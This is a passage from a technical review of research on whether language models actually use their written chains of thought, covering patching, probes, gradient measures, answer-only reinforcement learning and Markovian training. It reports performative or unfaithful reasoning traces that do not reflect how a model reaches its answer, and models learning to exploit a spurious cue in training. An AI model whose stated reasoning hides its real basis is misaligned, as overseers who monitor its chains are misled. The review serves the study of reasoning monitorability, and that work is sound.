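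Sathyanarayanan and colleagues themselves warn that a low index at one layer doesn't necessarily mean the model bypassed the chain, since the information may have moved to other tokens at an earlier layer. Averaging over layers makes a low index even weaker evidence of bypassing. A model that uses its chain only in a narrow band of layers, as Qwen3-4B seems to in the lookup task, would get a low average no matter how much it depended on the chain.

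### Solutions in the hidden states

A chain's hidden states can also contain more information than its words. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tested two small models on GSM8K problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the answer. It then copied the hidden state of a single token from the chain to the last token of the answer-only prompt.

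Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a chain of thought and 8.7% without one. With patching, at least one hidden state led to the correct answer on 99.5% of problems, including nearly all of those where the original chain had gone wrong. The patching result for Qwen 2.5 7B was 99.7%.

However, this counts a problem as solved if any patch works, and Mehrafarin and colleagues tested every token of the chain at about half the layers. A chain of 150 tokens in a 32-layer model therefore gives 2,400 attempts. When they replaced the hidden state in the successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of these patches still gave the correct answer, so the content of the hidden state mattered for most of them. But the fairer comparison would count how many problems random numbers solve at least once in 2,400 attempts. That might be many, given how often they worked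 in those places.

The patches may often have restarted the reasoning instead of delivering a solution. When the patched model wrote out its full working, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. States from the first quarter of the chain, before most of the arithmetic, worked best, and states from verbs worked far better than those from numbers in a calculation. With enough room to write, the model solved 80% of the problems when patched from one fixed position and layer in the first quarter. This is what we should expect if an early state mostly prompts the model to start working through the problem, despite the instruction not to. Mehrafarin and colleagues agree that early states carry reasoning-oriented information that needs space to unfold, but their paper's title suggests a finished solution.

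A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), reports that a simple classifier can predict from a single hidden state whether patching it will work. So patching doesn't succeed only by chance, although the classifier could be detecting either a solution or a readiness to reason. Neither result shows that the model used this information when it wrote its original answer, and where the original chain ended in a wrong answer, the model evidently didn't use the information well enough.

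*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) provides more direct evidence of unwritten content. The researchers gave two models a suggestion in the prompt and looked for where its influence travelled. They swapped hidden states between runs with different prompts, at the tokens of the question and at filler tokens in the response, such as line breaks and punctuation. This recovered between 2.3 and 8.1 times as much of the suggestion's effect as swapping them at the same number of random tokens. The hidden state of a line break can apparently help to carry a suggestion through the chain, even though a reader learns nothing from the line break itself.

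This complicates patching as a test of whether a model uses its chain of thought. The state at "Grunkum" may hold information beyond the word itself, and a patch replaces that too. In the lookup task, the switch to a predicted name makes it likely that the name itself mattered. In tests that only measure damage to performance, the cause could be the loss of either the written content or something else the network had stored with it.

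### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden states without changing them. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, using only the hidden states up to some point in its chain of thought. Ordinary probes, which use one token at a time, did little better than chance. Probes that used attention to combine information from many tokens worked.

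Boppana and colleagues compared these probes with forced answering and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the same partial chain. The monitor could reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate an answer, which made it less likely to solve the question itself. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with high accuracy from the start of the chain, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, both started near chance and improved together.

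To put a number on this, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the course of the chain. Their performativity rate is the average difference between the two slopes:

| Model and questions | Probe vs monitor | Forced answer vs monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

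A rate of 0.417 means that the monitor extracted information from the text at a very different pace from the probe, not that 41.7% of the chain was for show. The probes were trained on MMLU questions, which might have favoured MMLU, but forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern. The difference between the two sets of questions is much smaller for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1.

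One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before the chain began, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe initially predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer.

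The Python example shows one reason an early readable answer doesn't prove the model doesn't use the rest of the chain. The early answer may be provisional, and the model may change it if it finds a problem. Even if the answer never changes, the model could copy it from the end of the chain and keep the early version as a backup. Boppana and colleagues found that stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. This is strong evidence that the model rarely needs the rest of the chain on such questions, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

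In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a model uses its chain of thought. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from the middle of the network directly into probabilities for the next token, skipping the remaining layers. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and checked at each step whether the text had also reached that answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal commitment and the text matched on an average of 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the logit lens reading was barely changing while the model kept writing.

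Li and colleagues then replaced the text at such steps, and final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. So those steps mattered little, although repetition elsewhere in the chain could have made up for the loss. Their broader figure of 61.9% is less reliable, because the logit lens seems to miss some commitments. Another readout, Patchscopes, agreed with the logit lens on about three quarters of steps, and in almost all the others only Patchscopes detected the answer. The method also checks only for the correct answer, so it can't show when a model commits to a wrong one.

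### Reading a state is easier than controlling it

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check for this, an experimenter can change the hidden state along the direction the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Jia and Mu did this with the error-insertion experiments in the previous section, using probes trained on Gemma's hidden states around each inserted error to predict whether the model would follow the error, correct it or silently bypass it.

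The best probe for bypass was right 79.4% of the time, about 12 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The best probe for error propagation was right 86.2% of the time. These results depend heavily on the labels. The three-way probe scored 99.9% with labels from a simple keyword rule, but 75% after a language model relabelled the same examples. With the keyword labels, the probe could succeed partly by detecting which kind of edit the researchers had made. On 198 examples that people had labelled, the bypass probe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing "bypass".

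Jia and Mu then tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes. They generated 11,556 continuations using the direction from an error-propagation probe. None of the 726 bypass cases changed type, and steering along random directions was just as ineffective. When they combined eight directions at the strongest setting, 14 of 57 error-propagation cases changed (24.6%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 15% and 37%.

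The failure shows that a probe can predict well even when adding a fixed direction gives little control over the model. The model may still use the information in a way that adding a fixed direction can't imitate. The probes for early answers need the same kind of test before anyone can say that the model goes on to use the answer they read.

### Masks and gradients

Patching and probing both need some setup for each task. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any question, so they looked at how much the answer depends on the prompt and how much on the chain of thought.

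One set of measures uses attention masks, which stop some tokens from drawing on others. These measures compare the model's normal answer probabilities with those it gives when the answer can't draw directly on the question, or can't draw on the chain:

KL-DE = D(p(*y* | *q*, *t*) ‖ p(*y* | *t*))

KL-Nec = D(p(*y* | *q*, *t*) ‖ p(*y* | *q*))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A high KL-DE suggests a direct path from the question to the answer, while a high KL-Nec suggests that the chain of thought is necessary for the answer.

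The first mask does not isolate the effect of the chain's text as fully as the notation p(*y* | *t*) would imply. It keeps the answer from attending to the question, but the chain's hidden states were computed with attention to the question. If a line break can help carry a suggestion, information from the question can still reach the answer through those states without appearing in the text.

The other measures use gradients, which show how much the model's error on the answer would change if each token's input to the network changed very slightly. Jia and colleagues add up the size of this effect over the prompt's tokens and over the chain's tokens, then divide each sum by the total for all tokens. If the prompt contributes 2 units, the chain 6 and the answer's own tokens 2, then the prompt's share (Grad-DE) is 0.2 and the chain's share (Grad-Nec) is 0.6. However, a gradient describes only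 tiny changes, none of which amounts to swapping one word for another. The shares are also sums over tokens, so a long chain could score higher than a short one just by having more tokens.

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues used hard science questions on which a hint had changed a model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as did a measure of how well an outside model could predict the answer from the chain. KL-Nec wrongly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful.

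Jia and colleagues treat this as a bias in KL-Nec. It may instead arise because a model can use a chain without needing it. The hint is in the prompt, so a model that can no longer see its chain may still give the hinted answer. KL-Nec would then be low even if the model had written about the hint and taken its answer from what it wrote. The judges assessed whether the chain disclosed the hint, which is a test of faithfulness rather than causal necessity.

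The success of the gradient measures is also limited evidence that they track faithfulness, because there were only two models to rank and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a one-in-two chance of ordering them correctly. KL-DE has a separate problem when the model is almost certain of its answer, because the score then depends strongly on exactly how certain it is. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients in their training experiments, but a test on more models, with chains of equal length, would make that choice easier to defend.

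### When the test changes the mechanism

Model A in the earlier example normally copies its answer from its working, but might redo the sum if someone changed a number. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of very similar behavior in GPT-OSS-20B.

Kang and colleagues gave the model additions of two three-digit numbers, with chains of thought in a fixed format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relied on that number should write 641 next. The model wrote the number implied by the edit in 39.3% of all the steps they tested. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied an altered one about half the time. Kang and colleagues say that in the other half of cases the model must have settled on the answer independently of the chain, but it could also have recovered the sum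 from earlier lines, which were still correct.

When the model could continue freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the mistake in 73.3% of a sample of 60 continuations. In another 10%, it added an unnecessary step that made the error look intentional. For example, when an edit made the calculation of 252 + 175 begin with 252 + 500, the model subtracted 325 to reach the correct answer, 427.

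Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was changing how it worked in response to the edit. To test this, they recorded its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each token drew on each earlier one, while it solved 20 other, unedited problems. They then forced the model to use those patterns on the edited problems, which they could do because all the chains had the same format and their tokens lined up.

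| Attention pattern on the edited problem | Share of answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| From other edited problems | 14.7% |
| From unedited problems | 73.3% |

The control with attention patterns from other edited problems shows that freezing attention doesn't by itself make the model follow the edit. In normal use, the model apparently does take the number from the previous step, but it stops doing so when the number looks wrong. Based on text edits alone, we would have concluded that the model relied on this step only about a fifth of the time.

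Any single percentage from patching depends on the choice of layer. When Kang and colleagues replaced hidden states at one layer at a time, the model's output mostly reflected the change in layers 5 to 19 and mostly did not in layers above or below that range. They suggest that the early layers check the chain for errors, so a change made after this check is not caught.

These results come from one simple task, and mainly from one step in it; most other steps showed a weaker effect. The results are still enough to reject the general advice to treat text edits as an upper bound. Text edits gave higher scores than changes inside the network in the lookup task, but much lower scores in these additions. The tasks differ in how easily the model can detect the edit. GPT-OSS can check a sum of two small numbers almost immediately, while a model can detect that a name like Plivet is wrong only by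 going back to the list of facts.

### Do models use their chains more on harder tasks?

Most of the studies found that a model depends more on its chain as tasks get harder. One might expect this, because the model has less chance of finding the answer by a direct path. However, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the reverse for their weaker model.

| Study | What makes a task harder | What happens on harder tasks |
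|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu | The model gets more of the questions wrong | Inserted errors lead to more wrong answers |
| Boppana and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond instead of MMLU | The answer becomes readable at about the same pace inside the network and in the text |
| Sathyanarayanan and colleagues | Word problems need longer calculations | Patching the chain tends to do more specific damage |
| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, Qwen3-4B | More links to follow | Patches work about equally often (75–79%) |
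| Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, Qwen3-1.7B | More links to follow | Patches work less often, falling from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six |

Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies score answers. Suppose a weak model tries to follow an altered step but makes a mistake, and so gives a wrong answer other than the one the step predicts. Jia and Mu would take this as a sign that the chain matters, because they count any wrong answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the predicted answer, so they would record a failure. If models made more of these mistakes as tasks got harder, Jia and Mu's score would rise while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's fell.

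The lookup results give some support for this. Qwen3-1.7B's score on text edits was always 9 to 19 points above its patching score, so its text-edit score must have fallen from at least 77% with two links to at most 49% with six. A text edit replaces the name at every layer, so if the model still often fails to reach the predicted answer, one likely reason is a mistake on the remaining links. To test this, we would need to know how often the model kept its original answer in the six-link failures and how often it gave a new wrong one. Unchanged answers would support Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's conclusion that the weaker model's steps become mere narration.

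The tasks also get harder in different ways. GPQA-Diamond requires reasoning that a model can't easily do in one pass through the network. A longer lookup only adds more equally simple steps, and the prompt lists every fact the model needs. Selection could also affect the result, because Qwen3-1.7B solved only 120 of the 250 problems in the required format, and the six-link figure probably comes from a small and unusual subset of those.

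Differences between models are harder to separate from task difficulty, since the same task can be easy for one model and hard for another. Boppana and colleagues found that, on the same MMLU questions, answers became readable later in the chain in smaller DeepSeek models than in larger ones. Jia and Mu found that Llama, which was less accurate than Gemma, followed errors more often. Both results suggest that weaker models rely more on their chains, but the first only measures when an answer is available, and in the second, a confused model would also be counted as relying on its chain.

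Li and colleagues report that chains tended to help accuracy most in the settings where the text and the internal reading were least aligned. This finding and Boppana and colleagues' results could both hold, although they seem to conflict. A model might need the first half of its chain to find the answer and then write a second half that adds nothing. The chain would then help a lot even though many of its steps were out of alignment.

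There is fairly good evidence that models need their chains of thought more on harder tasks. It is much less certain that they also use each written step more, because a model near the limit of its ability may depend on a step and still fail to use its result in the right place. An experiment could distinguish needing the chain from using each step by varying difficulty within one task, both editing the text and patching the model's activations at the same steps, and reporting for each model how often the answer changed as predicted, stayed the same, or changed in some other way.

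## What training on correct answers does to the chain

To see what training does to the chain of thought, researchers have to test the same model before and after training that rewards only the final answer. Most of the tests so far used only finished models. Yu and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison with their two scores. CIR measures how much the answer's probability changes when the chain is cut short, and SR measures whether an outside reader can get the answer from the chain alone.

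### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that could follow instructions but had no training in long reasoning. They trained it on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and mark, such as small sudokus, ciphers and matrix manipulations. They chose tasks that the model could already solve some of the time, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Each task had 20,000 training examples. The model made eight attempts at each question, and its chains could run to 1,024 tokens.

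Training on correct answers improved the chains on some tasks and worsened them on others. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. But both scores rose on many tasks, including a geometry task where the model learned to write out its calculations.

A CIR below 0.1 doesn't always mean that the chain contributed nothing. Yu and colleagues compare the probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives smaller numbers than subtracting them would. A model would score about 0.1 if every cut lowered the probability of its answer from 0.98 to about 0.7, a noticeable loss.

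Some chains, however, had almost no reasoning left to cut. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B was writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions. Qwen2.5-3B wrote that the player needs to solve the puzzle to find the correct numbers. Yu and colleagues also tried a variant of the training algorithm on five tasks and got similar chains.

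### Accuracy gains and better chains

Yu and colleagues then checked whether tasks with larger gains in accuracy also had larger gains in CIR and SR. They used Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (ρ = 0.57), and this result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation with gains in CIR was weaker (ρ = 0.17) and could easily be due to chance.

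Where the model improved most, its chains tended to become more informative to a reader, but the model didn't reliably become more dependent on them. A developer who saw accuracy rise and the chains get clearer would have learned very little about whether the model depended on them.

The same contrast didn't appear in the other two sizes of the model:

| Model | Accuracy gain and CIR gain (ρ) | Accuracy gain and SR gain (ρ) |
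|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |

Both scores rose with accuracy in the smallest model, but neither clearly did in the largest. The 3B result therefore illustrates the distinction well but is poor evidence of a general rule. Together, the three models support only the weaker claim that a gain in accuracy does not reliably indicate either property.

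In the 3B model, CIR and SR consistently rose on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, but on the remaining tasks SR fell 63% of the time. Yu and colleagues also trained on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. They suggest that a model can't learn to solve problems like these without better intermediate steps. If so, rewarding correct answers favours a useful chain when the model has no easier way to reach them.

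### Training without a chain

Yu and colleagues' control model had the same training but had to answer without a chain, so comparing the two models shows whether the chains had helped with learning the puzzles. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model with a chain was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the control. On tasks where either score had ended higher, it was 18 points more accurate. Despite their weaknesses, the two scores did identify the tasks on which writing a chain helped.

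Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that the low-scoring tasks do benefit from written reasoning. They took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write worked solutions as if for a student. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate some of these solutions, without the final answers, and then gave it the same answer-only training as before.

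| Expert solutions imitated first | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Without the expert solutions, average accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With the larger sets of expert solutions, it reached roughly 50% to 63%. Good chains therefore raised accuracy by at least 20 points on tasks where the model's own chains hadn't helped. The control had shown only that the model's own chains were useless, which left open whether better ones could help.

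The reward was the same in every run, so the starting point must have made the difference. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. If none of its attempts contains real working, the reward can't select for it, and the model improves in some other way. After a few dozen examples, some attempts do contain working that leads to right answers, and the same reward strengthens it. Across the original 40 tasks, too, chains that started with higher scores tended to end with higher scores (correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR).

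The expert solutions may have taught the model both how to solve the puzzles and the habit of writing the solution out. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

### The case that the reward favours correct reasoning

Yu and colleagues present a chain from their MATH training as an example of clearer reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which happens to have the same area. A reader can get the answer from this chain, and the model may have done the same. The geometry is wrong, but a reward based only on the final answer still gives the chain the full reward.

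Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such cases are exceptions and that training on correct answers generally makes correct reasoning more common. Their argument needs three quantities for each question:

- *p* is the probability that the model writes a correct chain.
- α is the probability of a right answer after a correct chain.
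- β is the probability of a right answer after a flawed one.

Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, which they call logical coherence. An attempt's multiplier in training is its reward minus the average reward. This multiplier averages (1 − *p*)(α − β) for correct chains and −*p*(α − β) for flawed ones. If *p* is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average reward is 0.42, so attempts with correct chains get +0.48 on average and those with flawed chains get −0.12. GRPO, the training algorithm they analyse, also divides both figures by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change their signs. They conclude that correct chains become steadily more likely.

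The assumption requires only that correct chains and right answers tend to occur together, not that the answer comes from the chain. If models A and B from the earlier example both occasionally make mistakes, and B's steps always match its internal total, then α is 1 and β is 0 for both, although only A takes its answer from its working. Training therefore encourages correct working equally strongly in both. The theorem is about how good the text becomes, and it would hold even if no model used its chain to reach an answer.

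Wen and colleagues accept that α, the probability that correct reasoning reaches the right answer, may not always exceed β, the probability that flawed reasoning does. When it doesn't, training could reinforce flawed reasoning that tends to reach right answers.

### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues were responding to a dispute about whether this kind of training teaches models anything new. Researchers often report Pass@K, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts gives the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found in 2025 that with enough attempts, models without this training caught up with trained ones on this measure. They suggested that the training only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

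Wen and colleagues reply that the untrained models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if its answer and its chain are both correct. If *D* of *G* attempts meet this standard, the estimate is:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*)

C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of *D*. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, four have the right answer, and only one of those four has sound reasoning. Pass@2 is then 67%, but CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

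DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on mathematics with answer-only rewards. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the original model caught up with it under Pass@K as the number of attempts grew. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a third set that included a lot of physics.

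Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged whether the chains were correct. Wen and colleagues had it check each chain several times and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. The judge could still favour chains that are written out more fully, because a chain had to be complete as well as accurate to count as correct.

CoT-Pass@K therefore measures how good the chains are, not whether the model uses them. Nobody cut, edited or replaced a chain in these experiments. Suppose that, before training, a model solves a problem internally but writes down only half of the reasoning. CoT-Pass@K counts its attempt as a failure. The attempt would pass if training taught the model to write down the other half, even if it still reached the answer in the same way.

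The AIME results are still good evidence that training can improve what models write, and they don't contradict the results of Yu and colleagues. AIME problems resemble the MATH problems on which CIR and SR rose. Most of the tasks on which those scores collapsed were logic and matrix puzzles.

In a second training run by Wen and colleagues, the share of right answers that came with correct chains rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. When every attempt at a question is right, they all get the same reward, so training on that question no longer favors sound chains over flawed ones.

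### Training on the wrong traces

Judging whether a chain written in ordinary language is correct always involves some interpretation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, the network writes a trace in the format of A\*, a standard search algorithm. Each line records a cell that the search has found or finished with, its distance from the start, and its estimated distance from the goal. A program replays the trace and rejects it if any step is illegal or if the final path doesn't follow from it.

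Some networks learned from correct traces. Others learned from swapped traces, where each maze had its own correct path but the trace of a different maze. On mazes made of branching corridors, a network trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. On cave-like mazes with loops, training on correct traces gave 56.2% and training on swapped traces gave 89.1%. The networks trained on swapped traces wrote no valid traces.

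These networks clearly didn't need traces that made sense. They may have used the extra runs of the network to work out a path while writing irrelevant text, or they may have learned something general about grids from the traces during training. Checking whether the traces are valid can't show which, because it doesn't test how the network uses them.

Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They take this to mean that traces have to be consistent, not correct. Another reading is that when some traces are relevant, the network can learn to use them, and the irrelevant ones then mislead it. If every trace is irrelevant, the network can learn to ignore their content.

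They then gave the networks further training with GRPO. These results for the networks that had learned from correct traces come from test mazes of the same kind as their training mazes:

| | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, before | 79.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| Corridors, after | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88.0% |
| Caves, before | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
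| Caves, after | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |

The last column is the product of the first two. It is Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K for a single attempt, except that an exact checker replaces the judge model. Training raised this product in the corridors and lowered it in the caves, even though accuracy in the caves rose by 33 points.

Valid traces became rarer in the cave experiment, although the theorem seems to predict the opposite. The checker accepts a trace only if the path follows from it, so a valid trace always comes with a correct path, and α should exceed β. The theorem shows that correct chains get a positive adjustment on average, but every attempt adjusts the same network. If some kinds of flawed trace also lead to correct paths and are easier to produce, they can become common faster and displace the valid ones.

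However, the checker marks a whole trace invalid for a single illegal step, and these traces can run to thousands of tokens. The fall from 81.1% to 43.4% might therefore reflect just one illegal step in each of many otherwise valid traces.

### Better chains that matter less

None of these training experiments gave a model a different chain to see whether its answer would follow. Li, Zhu and colleagues ran that test before and after training in *Of Chains and Gains* (October 2026). Their models look at an image, describe its flaws in a chain of thought and then score its quality. Training rewarded agreement with human ratings, in one version for scoring an image close to its human rating and in another for ranking pairs of images correctly.

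To test the chain, Li and colleagues kept the image and replaced the model's chain with one it had written about a different image. If the model takes its score from the chain, the new score should match the quality of the other image. This table gives the rank correlations on one set of distorted images:

| Model | Own chain | Swapped chain, with ratings of the image shown | Swapped chain, with ratings of the other image |
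|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| 7B, trained on scores | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| 7B, trained on rankings | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| 32B, trained on scores | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

Before training, both models scored the image described in the chain and almost entirely ignored the image they were given. After training, the 7B models mostly scored the image they were given. The trained 32B model used both, but still followed the chain more closely than the image.

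Yet the chains had become much more informative. When the untrained 7B model scored images using the score-trained model's chains about the same images, its correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876. When the trained model used the untrained model's chains, its correlation fell only slightly, from 0.893 to 0.879. So after training, the 7B model depended less on its own chains, even though they had become more useful to another model.

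A trained model might also follow a swapped chain less because it is better at detecting when the description doesn't fit the image, as GPT-OSS-20B seemed to detect altered sums. That can't easily explain the exchange between the 7B models, where the chains described the right image. The 32B model's correlation fell from 0.819 to 0.659 in that exchange when it had to use the untrained model's chains, so the chain still mattered.

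The untrained models also show that removing the chain can be a misleading test of whether a model uses it. The swap shows that these models followed their chains almost completely, yet replacing the chains with filler of the same length did no real harm, and the 7B model's correlation even rose by 0.05. The models used their chains but didn't need them, and the filler test alone would not detect that use. The same could be true of some of the models with low CIR scores in Yu and colleagues' results.

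Li and colleagues also tried to change the scores by shifting the network's internal state along a direction that encodes image quality. The rank correlation changed by at most 0.005, which they took as further evidence that the score doesn't depend on the chain. This evidence is weak because a shift that raised every score equally would leave the ranking unchanged. The untrained models didn't respond either, even though they followed swapped chains most closely.

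Li and colleagues' last experiment shows how readily a model rewarded only for its answers learns to use whatever predicts the right one. They added a cue to the prompt, and the cue matched the human ratings on about 90% of training images. One cue was a claim that the image came from a good or bad source, and another was the length of some irrelevant text. Models trained this way scored better as long as the cue stayed reliable. The correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.881 to −0.027 when the source claims were reversed, and from 0.891 to 0.594 when the text lengths were reversed. Models trained with the same cues in random order were almost unaffected.

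*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that chains sometimes became easier to monitor during answer-only training, depending on the training data. This improvement came with less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, not with a stronger dependence on the reasoning.

### From small models to frontier models

All of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the clearest declines come from models with 7 billion or fewer. Yu and colleagues also trained their models only briefly, on about 156 batches of questions per task. Frontier developers train much larger models for far longer, on many kinds of problems at once, and let them write chains many times longer than 1,024 tokens.

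The tasks may matter more than the size of the models. A model can easily answer without using its chain when a puzzle has a shortcut or an image stays in view. Long mathematical proofs and software projects may not allow this, so rewarding correct answers could favour chains that the model uses, as it seems to have done on MATH. But frontier models can also do more without writing anything, so a large model may not need its chain on a problem where a small model does.

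The few comparisons across sizes don't settle this. In Yu and colleagues' 7B model, SR generally rose, but CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. In the image study, the 32B model kept more of its dependence on the chain than the 7B models did. Fu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 relied on its written solutions and GPT-4 did not, but those are different models, so training is only one possible reason for the difference. Anthropic's hint study tested a frontier model, but it measured whether the model's chains disclosed a hint, not whether its answers came from those chains.

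A direct test would swap chains in one frontier model before and after its reinforcement learning, on tasks of varying difficulty. Developers keep the intermediate versions this would require, but outside researchers rarely have access to them.

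## Training a model to answer from the chain alone

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't stop it from answering directly from the question without using its chain of thought, and on some tasks models learn to do this. Some researchers have tried to prevent it, so that the model has to take its answer from the chain.

One way to make the answer depend on the chain is to have a separate program produce it. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues had a model rewrite the question in a formal language or as code, which a program then executed. The answer follows from the code, and anyone who edits the code can work out what the new answer should be. But many tasks, such as continuing a passage of text, have no answer that a program could compute. The model could also work out the answer first and write code that only prints it.

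Paul and colleagues still had a language model produce the answer. In *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), they used causal mediation analysis to estimate how strongly the chain affects the answer, and developed FRODO, a two-module training method, to increase that effect. Viteri and colleagues went further by removing the question, so that the model had to answer from the chain alone.

### Markovian training

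Viteri and colleagues first posted their method in April 2024, and the current version of the paper dates from 2026. They call it Markovian training, after Markov processes, in which what happens next depends only on the present state. Here the present state is the chain. Training on a question works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes a chain, up to a fixed number of tokens.
2. The training program removes the question and gives the same model only the chain.
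3. The program reads off the probability that the model now gives to the correct answer.
4. An untrained copy of the model writes its own chain for the question, and the program scores it in the same way.
5. The program adjusts the network so that chains with higher scores become more likely.

The model reads its chain afresh in step 2, so the hidden states from when it wrote the chain are gone as well. Information about the question can reach the answer only through the words. The reward is:

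R = ln π(answer | chain) − ln π′(answer | baseline chain)

Here π is the model in training and π′ is the untrained copy, which wrote the baseline chain. If π gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and π′ gives it 0.2, the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Markovian training still rewards the model only for a correct answer and doesn't grade the chain, but the model has to answer from the chain alone, without seeing the question. Suppose a model can add 17 + 25 + 38 without writing out the steps. In ordinary training, it could write "I'll add these in order" and get the full reward. In Markovian training it would get very little, because that sentence doesn't contain the numbers.

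To improve the reward, the program follows this gradient, where u is the model in its role as writer of the chain:

∇E[R] = E[R × ∇ ln u(chain | question) + ∇R]

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which trains the model to write chains that earn a higher reward. The second arises because the network being trained also calculates the reward, so changing its weights can make the correct answer more probable after the same chain. This second term trains the model to predict the correct answer from the chain.

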